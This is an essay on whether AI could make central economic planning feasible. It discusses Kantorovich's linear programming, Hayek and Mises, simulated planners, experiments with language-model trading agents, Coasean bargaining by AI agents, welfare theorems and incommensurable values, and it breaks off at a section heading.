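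Ten years before *Human Action*, Kantorovich discussed a problem much like the one that Mises thought would defeat his director, how to build a house. Builders could often make a bridge, a school or a garage from reinforced concrete, brick or stone, and Soviet design offices chose the material separately for each structure, often arbitrarily. Kantorovich proposed that planners list two or three good variants of each structure, with the materials and labour each required, and choose the variants for the whole region at once. He thought his method could handle 100 to 200 structures.

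*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed central planning to be impossible in principle. Linear programming supports this judgement about Mises, at least for economies that a linear program can describe. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* objects that computation differs from economic calculation, which uses market prices to find opportunity costs, and that human preferences determine those costs. But a shadow price is an opportunity cost, and it depends on preferences through the weights of 3 and 4. A planner who already knows people's preferences can therefore do the calculation without exchange. If preferences can be learned only through exchange, the planner doesn't know what people want, but Mises had granted that it does.

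Kirzner (1976) made a better objection in *The 1975 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics*. He agreed that choosing the best plan is a mathematical problem once the ends and means are given, but he objected to treating a whole society as one firm, because nobody knows all of a society's ends and means. Hayek had made the same argument, and better mathematics doesn't overcome it.

### Where the weights come from

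For the Plywood Trust, the state had fixed the proportions of the five kinds of wood, so Kantorovich did not need to ask what each was worth. He also mentioned a variant with two products in which the planner maximises the value of output in roubles, but he assumed that the value of each product was known.

A planner with complete knowledge of one person's preferences could work out the weights. If the person would give up four batches of stoves for three of bicycles, the planner can give stoves a weight of 3 and bicycles a weight of 4. But these weights hold only near a particular plan, because someone with many bicycles and no stove will want a stove more. The plan with no stoves came from treating the fifty-second batch of bicycles as worth as much as the first. With more than one person, the weights also depend on how much each person's wants count, which can't be determined from data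 about steel.

Errors in the weights can matter even when they leave the plan unchanged. Suppose the weights were 4 for stoves and 3 for bicycles. The best plan would still be 40 batches of stoves and 20 of bicycles, but the shadow prices would be reversed, to 5/3 for steel and 2/3 for labour. At those prices, a batch of bicycles made by the first new method would cost 5.67 and be worth only 3. A planner who swapped the weights by mistake could therefore run the best possible plan and still make the wrong decision about new technology.

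In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) said that economists could describe production better than demand and consumers' preferences, which complicated the choice of what to maximise. He suggested that one can compromise between several criteria, or optimise production and leave consumption to experts, but added that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

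### Large plans, indivisible projects and change

Size has become much less of an obstacle to solving linear programs. In 1939 Kantorovich expected a problem to take up to five or six hours by hand. By 1975 he was describing computers that could handle thousands of constraints and hundreds of thousands of variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the time needed to solve a linear program grows only as a power of its size, rather than exponentially. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation shouldn't be an issue, and that the remaining question is whether the planner would know what to compute.

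A plan for a million products in a thousand places over fifty weeks has 50 billion quantities in it, even before accounting for how they interact. Linear programs also assume that every quantity can be divided, which is wrong for things like bridges that must be built whole.

Indivisible projects are harder to plan, and they can leave the planner without useful prices. Suppose a planner has 10 tonnes of steel and three possible projects. Project A takes 6 tonnes and is worth 9, while projects B and C each take 5 tonnes and are worth 7 each. The best plan is to build B and C, which are worth 14 in total. Steel would have to cost at least 1.5 per tonne to rule out A, but B and C are worth building only if it costs no more than 1.4. So no single price of steel leads to the best plan, and the planner has to compare combinations of projects.

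With many projects there are too many combinations to compare one by one. The general problem, integer programming, is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Mathematicians have not proved that such a method is impossible, and many practical problems are easier than the worst case. When Kantorovich planned how to cut 100 sets of boards from standard lengths of timber, the linear program happened to give whole numbers, and its plan used 90 lengths instead of the 100 that the simplest method needed.

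Mistakes in the data do a different kind of harm. Suppose the data show 100 tonnes of steel but only 90 exist. A planner who knew this from the start could reach a value of 193.3. One who found out after making the 20 batches of bicycles would have enough steel for only 35 batches of stoves, and would end with a value of 185 and five unused worker-months.

Critics objected that the data Kantorovich's method needed could be missing or doubtful. He replied that any normally run enterprise already has these figures, and he blamed mismanagement when they were missing. He also thought that errors would mostly average out. The larger of two eggs may be rotten, but someone who takes the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 is very unlikely to have chosen badly overall.

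The first reply leaves out Hayek's facts of time and place, which even a well-run firm may never write down. The second holds only if the errors are unrelated. If every factory exaggerates its need for steel because it expects the ministry to cut its request, the errors are all overestimates. Kantorovich acknowledged in 1975 that planning depends on giving people a personal interest in providing correct and complete information.

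Uncertainty about future events multiplies the work, because the planner needs to decide what to do in each case. Twenty events that may or may not happen, such as a drought or a mine closure, allow more than a million possible futures. Planners can group similar futures or revise the plan as events unfold, as private firms do.

### Can a calculation problem be undecidable?

Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, however long it runs. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable.

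*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates Mises's theory of action into formal logic. Its language has five kinds of object (actors, actions, ends, things and times) and six basic relations, such as an actor ranking one end above another at a given time. From the axioms and some added premises, the paper derives results such as the existence of opportunity cost and diminishing marginal utility. An accompanying computer-checked file shows that the axioms are consistent.

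They also define CALC (economic calculation), the problem of deciding whether a given economy has any feasible allocation that achieves a given target. They state that CALC is undecidable once the theory includes production. Their argument is that for every computer program and input, one can construct a model economy that imitates the program running on that input. An algorithm that solved CALC for every economy would then also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The paper only sketches this argument, in its plans for future research, and the computer-checked file doesn't cover it.

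Even if the full proof succeeds, it will have little bearing on planning a particular economy. It would show that no single algorithm works for all model economies, including ones built to imitate arbitrary programs. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for every program. The paper's models also have no end date, whereas a planner with finite stocks, a finite list of possible actions and a five-year horizon has finitely many plans, which a computer could in principle check one by one. Undecidability doesn't favour markets over planners, since traders and their computers could not solve CALC in general either.

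In a footnote, Komendarczyk and colleagues say they don't claim to rule out a being, such as a deity, with full insight into every human valuation and full ability to predict the future. They limit the result to algorithms that run on physical devices and to what the paper's formal language can express. This exception would not cover an AI that knew everyone's preferences but had to compute like any other machine, because it could not foresee everything. The result would limit such an AI's reasoning about means, but not its knowledge of ends.

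The paper sketches a second result that is closer to the problem of the weights. Two people in symmetrical positions are interchangeable in the formal language, so no formula can express that an allocation is best for society. Adding prices to the language makes such a formula possible. Komendarczyk and colleagues present this as a version of Mises's argument about pricing. But their language starts with only each person's own ranking and has nothing that compares one person with another, so it's not surprising that it cannot express a social optimum. The sketch doesn't show that prices are the only addition that would help, and weights on different people's wants seem likely to help too.

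### A simulated planner against simulated markets

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulates economies in which a planner clearly outperforms two kinds of market. Each economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives demand data with an average error of about 3% and calculates how much every sector must produce, including what other sectors will use. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The "meta-market" has smoother prices and more hedging, modeled as extra supply in proportion to demand.

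A scoring program uses 25 random sets of weights to combine eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. Lower scores are better.

| | Planner | Meta-market | Ordinary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.1018 | 0.2679 | 0.3072 |
| Five further economies | 0.1100 | 0.2697 | 0.3127 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for shocks that would reverse the result and found none. In the closest case, a supply shortage, the planner scored 0.237 and the meta-market 0.318.

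The paper is frank about why this is weak evidence for planning. Several features of the simulation favour the planner:

- In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and no firm can enter them. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, so about 59 empty sectors are to be expected every time.
- Only the planner uses the table of what each sector needs from the others. Firms neither buy inputs nor plan around shortages of them.
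- The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no shock can reveal any.
- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand where capacity allows. Neither market has anything similar.

The last rule explains much of the planner's success in a simulated fuel crisis, where 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 67% under the meta-market. Governments in market economies also hold fuel reserves and ration in emergencies, so the comparison is partly between having such a rule and not having one.

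The scoring program also has an accounting error. If making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, a country that needs 80 tonnes for final use has to produce 100. The planner correctly aims for 100, but the scoring program compares that total with the 80 tonnes people want, without subtracting the 20 tonnes used up in production.

The planner also receives averages of the hidden local information in each region, with some error. Hayek doubted that a planner could get this information. The simulation still somewhat supports the view that arithmetic is not the main difficulty. A separate test of a network with 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, but it covered only the linear equations, without the markets or the shocks.

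Weighting the eleven losses at random allows for disagreement about which matters most, but it cannot make a unit of pollution comparable with a unit of corruption. Fernández Salguero notes that the scales are arbitrary, and that a weighted sum lets enough extra output make up for violations of rights.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has claimed that big data will finally make a planned economy possible, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023). Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reply that such proposals are not fundamentally different from Lange's model of the 1930s. The comparison holds for planners who adjust prices in response to shortages. Calculating prices from complete data is closer to Kantorovich's method, and the main question is then whether the planner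 can get the data.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could move much of this knowledge to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each café needs both physical assets, such as ovens, and knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes; neither is useful without the other. Contracts cannot specify how much effort a manager should put into learning local tastes.

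If the manager cannot pass on the knowledge, the manager should own the ovens, because headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens it doesn't know how to use. Ownership also gives the manager more reason to learn what the neighbours like, since an owner could still earn something after a quarrel with headquarters.

AI changes this if it can turn the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can hold. Central ownership is then certain to produce more in total if

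λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction of both cafés raises the return on each party's effort, and α is the share of that return that a manager could get without headquarters. If α is 20%, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the return by more than 60%, and it may be better for smaller increases too.

A headquarters that can attend to only a few cafés gains less from owning them all. With N cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes

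λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same 20%, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K as well as to make knowledge transferable. One of their early examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

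In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. In a franchise, headquarters often has the harder skills, such as marketing and managing supply chains, while a manual sets out much of what the local shop does. With AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre when businesses depend heavily on each other. Which effect is larger probably depends on who gets access to good AI, which the model doesn't include.

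Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from this model, and those doubts seem justified. A chain that owns all its cafés still buys flour and ovens from other firms at market prices. The model shows when one firm should own more, but it doesn't show how a planner would value an oven if no other firms existed. It does weaken Hayek's claim that local knowledge has to stay local, where cameras, sales records or conversations can capture that knowledge.

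How much they can capture is in dispute. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. An AI could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody has to choose what to record, and may keep the transcript and leave out the handshake. This limits any particular data set, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit, since someone can add the handshake later. The essay also concedes that machines now drive well, although driving was once a standard example of knowledge nobody could write down.

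### Preferences for goods nobody has tried

The Cosmos Institute essay also argues that some of the knowledge a planner would need doesn't exist yet. It begins with Kirzner's story of a mother with a crying child. A salesman sells her a toy for five dollars, and the child calms down. She then sees that the toy is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but never thought of combining them, because she lacked what Kirzner calls alertness. The essay argues that a planner could collect every fact about production and preferences and still lack alertness.

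The story shows that someone can have the facts without noticing what they make possible, but not that a machine couldn't notice. A planner with shadow prices can test any production method, but someone or something has to propose it first. A computer could try combinations of household objects, although the number of combinations is enormous and it would need some way to guess which ones a child would like. Alertness in this sense is a search problem, and so a problem of ability, like the one Mises's director faced.

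The essay's other example, the Sony Walkman, is harder to answer. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita released it in 1979 despite his colleagues' opposition. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. According to the essay, people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so no amount of data about what they wanted beforehand would have revealed that preference.

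The surveys alone don't establish this. People may already have preferred music on the move to silence but failed to picture the device when an interviewer described it. Their answers would then have been wrong, and an agent with complete knowledge of their preferences would have known that. Or they may have had no preference yet but would reliably have come to like the Walkman after a week's use. A planner could predict that with enough knowledge of human psychology, but not from a ranking of the goods people already knew.

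The sufficiency claim is harder to defend if what people come to want depends on what happens to them. Someone might have come to love the Walkman if friends had bought one first, and to find it antisocial if they had not. In that case there was no fact in 1978 about whether the person preferred a Walkman to a better home stereo, so more knowledge could not have completed the ranking. A planner who foresaw both outcomes would still have to choose which preference to bring about, and neither preference could settle the choice in advance.

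Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat preferences as one more kind of knowledge that machines may struggle to learn, especially when the preferences are unusual. This fits existing tastes that are hard to predict, but not tastes that haven't formed yet.

In the stove and bicycle economy, a planner could easily calculate what a new product would cost. A batch of portable players that took one tonne of steel and one worker-month would use resources worth 7/3, so the batch would have to be worth more than that. The planner could test this by making a few batches and seeing what people thought after using them. Such a trial doesn't require private ownership, but private ownership lets many people run trials without each other's permission, whereas a single planner would never try a product it considered hopeless. A planning system could set aside steel and labour for people whose ideas the planner thinks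 are bad, but it would have to decide how much to give them without knowing what the trials would find.

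## AI agents that trade for people, and how far the market analogy reaches

In a market, people act on their own preferences, so nobody has to collect those preferences in one place. But searching and haggling take time, and many deals that would benefit both sides never happen. AI agents that know what their owners want could search and haggle for them. If that worked well enough, even very capable AI would not need to plan centrally.

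### Barter, a hub and an exchange

Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents can trade in a very simple economy. Each agent starts with one good and wants a different one. Each agent takes one action per round and succeeds if it gets the good it wants.

When agents bartered, very small groups did well, but the success rate fell below 50% with 8 to 12 agents. Imas and Krishnan then added a central hub with what they call omniscience, which improved results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The IOUs never became money, although the models could explain in conversation why using them that way would make sense. In the last version, agents could post bids and offers in money on an exchange, and all of them got what they wanted.

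A planner who knows what everyone wants can arrange some trades without prices. Imas and Krishnan conclude that a hierarchy without a numeraire (a common unit for prices) isn't enough, which would count against such a planner if it held in general, but the following trade doesn't require one. Suppose Ann has apples and wants chickens, Ben has chickens and wants a toothbrush, and Cleo has a toothbrush and wants apples. No two of them can both get what they want by swapping. A planner who knows all this can draw an arrow from each person to whoever has the good that person wants. The arrows form a loop, and each person gives their good to the person pointing at them.

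If exactly one agent wants each good, every agent is on a loop, and a planner can satisfy N agents with N transfers. If two agents want the same good, the planner can't satisfy both, with or without money. Top trading cycles, an algorithm devised by David Gale and published by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf in 1974, extends the idea to agents with full rankings. Each agent points to its favourite remaining good, agents on loops trade and leave, and the others point again. The algorithm needs only ordinal preferences.

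The loops also explain why barter is hard. If wants are random, then on average only about one agent in a market of any size belongs to a pair who can satisfy each other directly. Everyone else has to accept an unwanted good and pass it on. The number of pairs is a minor obstacle, since 12 agents form only 66.

A short program with the same information would have solved the problem, so the hub's poor result reflects these agents and this protocol. The exchange's success also provides little evidence about prices as signals. In the run with eight agents, the exchange handled 23 messages in each direction and its prices never changed, so no one could have learned from them what was scarce. Money was useful because it let an agent sell to one partner and buy from another, but this is different from valuing inputs, which concerned Mises, or transmitting local facts, which concerned Hayek.

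Language-model agents can also do well without money when an algorithm matches them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation with central mechanisms that collect rankings and assign partners, as some cities do for school places. The central mechanisms generally gave more efficient results. The matches were also more stable, meaning that fewer pairs would have preferred each other to the partners they got. In comparable tests, the agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did.

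### When agents have to find the price

Using money does not guarantee that agents trade well when they have to discover the price themselves. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade a single good, and each knows only their own price limit, which is between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieve, and the price spread measures how far prices are from $2.00.

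| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Price spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Smith's human subjects | – | – | 3.5% |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without reaching a deal, and in the fourth round they achieved only 36% of the possible gains. These models are no longer the newest, and the three conditions are too few to show that larger models trade worse in general.

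AI agents that trade do not always do better when they know more about each other's preferences. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge with ten models. In one setting, two agents exchange two kinds of goods, and each agent knows either how the other ranks the goods or exactly what each good is worth to the other. Moving from rankings to exact values raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% of the maximum to 86%, but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91%.

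The losses were larger in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted a single price. When agents learned everyone's exact values instead of only the ranking of those values, efficiency fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7.

Suppose a good is worth $90 to the buyer and costs the seller $30. A seller who knows about the $90 may ask for $85, and a buyer who knows about the $30 may offer $35. They then miss a deal that would have gained them $60 in total. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish using information to find a valuable trade from using it to take a larger share. Extra information can't hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can hurt agents who bargain against each other, because it changes what the other side demands.

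This problem comes from giving complete knowledge to rivals. A single agent trying to maximise the total gains would not face it, because it could assign the goods to whoever valued them most.

### Bargaining on behalf of owners

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining is cheap. Suppose a workshop's smoke does $500 of harm a month to a neighbour, and a filter costs $300 a month. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the workshop will buy the filter. If the workshop has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it $400 a month to install one. Either way the smoke stops, but who pays depends on who has the right. If reaching and enforcing the second deal costs more than the $200 a month they would gain from it, it won't happen.

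In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents could make millions of such deals. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, an agent knows that its owner's child has asthma, and it quotes delivery trucks a fee for entering the street. A truck's agent either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions.

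Some owners may hold out for absurd sums. For a building project, Krier proposes a club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer. Krier argues that owners then do best by being honest, because they all receive the same price and exaggerating can only make the deal fail.

Suppose a developer needs the agreement of three homeowners, who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all must receive the same price, each has to get at least $30,000, or $90,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to $130,000, the third owner can claim to need $40,000 and collect it. If the developer would pay only $75,000, the deal fails, even though the three minimums add up to $60,000 and everybody could have gained. Such losses are hard to avoid. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and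 a seller keep their valuations private and either might value the good more, no voluntary scheme that pays for itself can ensure every mutually beneficial trade.

A mediator who knew all four people's preferences could find a deal at $75,000 without asking anyone, but would still have to divide the remaining $15,000. Each person would prefer a larger share, so their preferences don't determine how to divide it.

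Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious than Krier. They expect agents to sharply cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a sequel to the barter experiment, Krishnan and Imas simulated this congestion. They gave customers hidden preferences over six features of service providers, such as building contractors. A language model that read the customers' free-text descriptions produced better matches than a standard form did. But when every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. A limit on messages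 might also have helped, though it would treat urgent and idle requests the same.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, imagines AI agents trading in their own currency. If two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, one person's agent can give way in exchange for some of the other agent's currency, then spend it on something its owner cares about more. The paper also warns about the speed of such markets. High-speed trading algorithms probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, and a crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. The paper therefore treats the permeability of the boundary between the agents' economy and the human one as a central choice.

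### Two markets with real people

In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 people each had $100 to spend and spoke to Claude for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then made 186 deals without consulting them, worth just over $4,000 in total. Of the participants who answered the question, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

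The company also ran parallel versions of the market in which a weaker model represented some people. Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same one for $38. The median price was $12, and on average Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

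One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but didn't know about the first snowboard. Whether he preferred the second one to $50 depended on what he already owned, so an agent with complete knowledge of his preferences would have known not to buy it.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of ignorance more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude what they liked to read. Each employee and their agent also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while random guessing would match 22 or 23. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

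Both experiments involved volunteers from one company trading cheap items with colleagues. In both, the model an agent ran on mattered more than its instructions. Those instructions came from the participants in Project Deal and from Anthropic's researchers in re-runs of Project Swap. But other evidence suggests that an agent's owner still matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied substantially from person to person even when people delegated to agents.

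### When market outcomes are efficient

Economists have a precise result about what markets achieve. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, any competitive equilibrium is efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The conditions are roughly these:

- Every good or side effect that people care about has a market.
- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because each is too small to influence them.
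- People know what they are buying, and each buys the best combination they can afford.
- People always want a little more of something.

The proof is short when people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the person who gains couldn't have afforded their new goods, or they would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, since otherwise they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the old one. But it consists of the same goods at the same prices, so it must cost the same, which is a contradiction.

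Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take the welfare theorems as a benchmark and ask what happens when AI agents misunderstand their owners. An owner may get the wrong goods, and the mistakes can distort prices for everyone else. Prices are not distorted if each consumer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Independence seems unlikely if millions of agents run on the same few models, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from laboratories and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high together, which violates the welfare theorems' assumption that markets are competitive.

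Krier concedes that the conditions often fail, citing a 1986 result by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz that side effects are the norm in economies with imperfect information and missing markets. Krier hopes that agents will create many of the missing markets. If they did, more outcomes would be efficient, but efficient outcomes can still be very bad.

### One dose of medicine

Suppose a pharmacy has one dose of a medicine, and two people's agents bid for it. Both agents know their owners perfectly.

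| | Rich bidder | Poor bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $10 million | $3,000 |
| Benefit of the dose | One week less of a mild illness | Survival, and about 40 more years of life |
| Highest possible bid | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Bid as a share of wealth | 0.2% | 100% |

The rich bidder gets the dose for just over $3,000. This is efficient, because the poor bidder can't offer enough to make the rich one sell. If the poor bidder had owned the dose from the start, he would have refused to sell it for $20,000, which is also efficient. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either outcome, and bargaining would not change one into the other.

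With perfect credit, the poor bidder could borrow $20,000 against forty years of wages. If he can't, the first condition fails because a market is missing. AI agents might make such loans easier to arrange, but a bidder who will never earn much would still lose, however good the credit market.

Bids reflect how much money a person has as well as how much they want the dose. Krier accepts this, giving the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. He leaves the starting distribution of rights to courts and democratic politics, and proposes vouchers so that everybody can have a capable agent. In the pharmacy, a voucher would get the poor bidder an excellent negotiator, but the bidder would still have only $3,000 to spend. Krier also suggests giving people a basic allocation of computing credits, and deciding some matters by equal votes instead of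 money. Equal votes remove the influence of wealth, but they give a person whose life is at stake no more weight than a person with a mild illness, and someone has to decide which matters go to a vote.

A currency for agents could solve part of the problem. In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an imaginary auction with equal budgets as a test of fair shares. If both bidders received 100 tokens a year for everything they wanted, the poor bidder, who is sick, would offer all 100 and the rich one perhaps two. But the poor bidder would then have nothing left for the rest of the year, so equal budgets don't help people equally when their needs differ. Budgets also stay equal only if nobody can buy tokens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might exchange agent currencies for ordinary money under regulation, and the easier that is, the more the rich bidder's $10 million will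 count.

Side effects can change who gets the medicine. Suppose the poor bidder's illness is contagious, and treating him would protect ten neighbours who would each pay $2,000 to avoid it. Together with his $3,000, they could bid $23,000 and win. Krier hopes agents will form this kind of coalition. But each neighbour would do best if the others paid, so an agent loyal to its owner has a reason to understate what protection is worth. Suppose instead that the rich bidder's use of the medicine made bacteria resistant to it. Some of the victims would be people who fall ill in twenty years, who may not have been born yet and have no agent bidding for them. Small children and animals can't instruct an agent either, so anyone who bids for them has to decide what is good for them.

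Differences in agent quality add to the advantages of wealth. In Project Deal, the difference was only a few dollars per item, but the same percentages would be large for rents or wages. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested language-model agents did poorly on a bargaining task when the setting was asymmetric. Krier expects competition to help because users will abandon agents that serve them badly, but users in Project Deal mostly didn't notice when their agents did so.

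### Does one mind need prices?

A woman can skip cello practice for a walk without compensating the part of her that wanted to practise. She may need some idea of how much practice a walk is worth, but she doesn't need money or anyone to trade with. The same holds for an AI weighing its own goals. If it had a complete ranking of every combination it could choose, it could pick the highest without using exchange rates between its goals.

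In a large problem, exchange rates between goals or resources save much calculation, as shadow prices do. An AI could also use prices to divide up its work. Suppose it runs a thousand copies of itself on different parts of a task, with a limited supply of computing time to share. If the AI set a price for each hour, each copy could decide how much to use without consulting the others. Such prices resemble market prices in that they ration something scarce. But the copies don't own anything, and if they all want the same outcome, they have no reason to bargain over who gets the gains. The barter experiment is a poor model of this case because each of its agents had its own goal.

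The analogy fails in a different way when one AI serves several people. The family's assistant has to take shop prices into account, since they determine what $4,000 will buy, but they don't show whether the daughter's cello lessons matter more than her brother's phone. The assistant could let the children bid with their pocket money, but then the result would depend on who had more of it. The parents would probably, and rightly, find this odd, since they never intended pocket money to measure how much each child's wishes count. In the wider economy, incomes affect how much each person's wishes count, whether or not anybody intended it.

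### Paying for benefit instead of sales

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute want prices to reflect how much customers benefit. As Cosmos Institute summarises their proposal, markets usually pay for proxies, such as hours, subscriptions or engagement, because measuring the benefit to each of millions of customers would be too expensive. Large suppliers can also dictate terms to individual customers. Klingefjord and Edelman propose competing AI intermediaries that people would join voluntarily. Each would pool many customers, assess how they fared, and pay suppliers according to the benefit they delivered.

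A language course, for example, earns the same monthly fee whether or not its students learn anything. An intermediary acting for 10,000 students could pay the course only for those who can hold a conversation after a year. This would give the course a reason to teach well, and perhaps to turn away students it couldn't help.

The Cosmos Institute objects that someone has to define the benefit. Users might set broad limits, but the intermediary would have to translate them into criteria it could check, which most people would never look at. If intermediaries competed, users would have to choose between rival theories of their own good, and the institute doubts that this is better than choosing between rival products.

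This objection is more serious for some services than for others. A student who wants to talk to her grandmother in Portuguese can say so in advance, and a recorded conversation would show whether she has learned to do it. The intermediary only has to check a result she chose. The objection is much stronger for a news service or a companion app, where a user may be pleased with something that does her no good. If the intermediary pays according to her ratings, it is again paying for satisfied preferences. To overrule her ratings, it needs another standard of what is good for her, which her preferences alone may not provide.

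## One person choosing between goods that resist comparison

An agent that trades for someone needs to know which of two things that person prefers, but sometimes the person prefers neither to the other. The standard example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre in wartime France. The student could try to reach Britain and join the Free French, who were fighting the Nazis, or stay home with his mother, who badly needed him.

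Suppose an AI assistant could tell him exactly what would happen. If he leaves, he will reach Britain and do useful work as a radio operator, and his mother will spend the war alone and miserable. If he stays, she will be content and the Free French will have one fewer operator. He believes all of this and still finds neither option better. He has no settled rate for trading off his mother's happiness against his contribution to the war, so the assistant can't find one by studying him.

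### The small-improvement test

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. A ranking that contains such a pair is incomplete, so no utility function represents it. The student's lack of a preference doesn't yet show that his options are incommensurable, because people also have no preference between equally good options. The small-improvement test tells the two cases apart:

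1. The student judges that neither staying nor leaving is better.
2. The assistant finds a slightly safer route to Britain, which makes leaving better than it was.
3. He still doesn't judge that leaving is better than staying.
4. If staying and leaving by the old route had been equally good, anything better than the old route would also be better than staying. The new route is not, so the options were not equally good.

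A choice between two identical banknotes would fail this test, because adding a free coffee to one of them would decide it. Chang (2002) named the argument in *The Possibility of Parity*, but R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

Options are not incommensurable just because they offer different kinds of good. If the student were almost certain to drown on the way to Britain, staying would clearly be better, although he would still be choosing between his mother and his country.

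### Ignorance, incomparability, parity or vagueness

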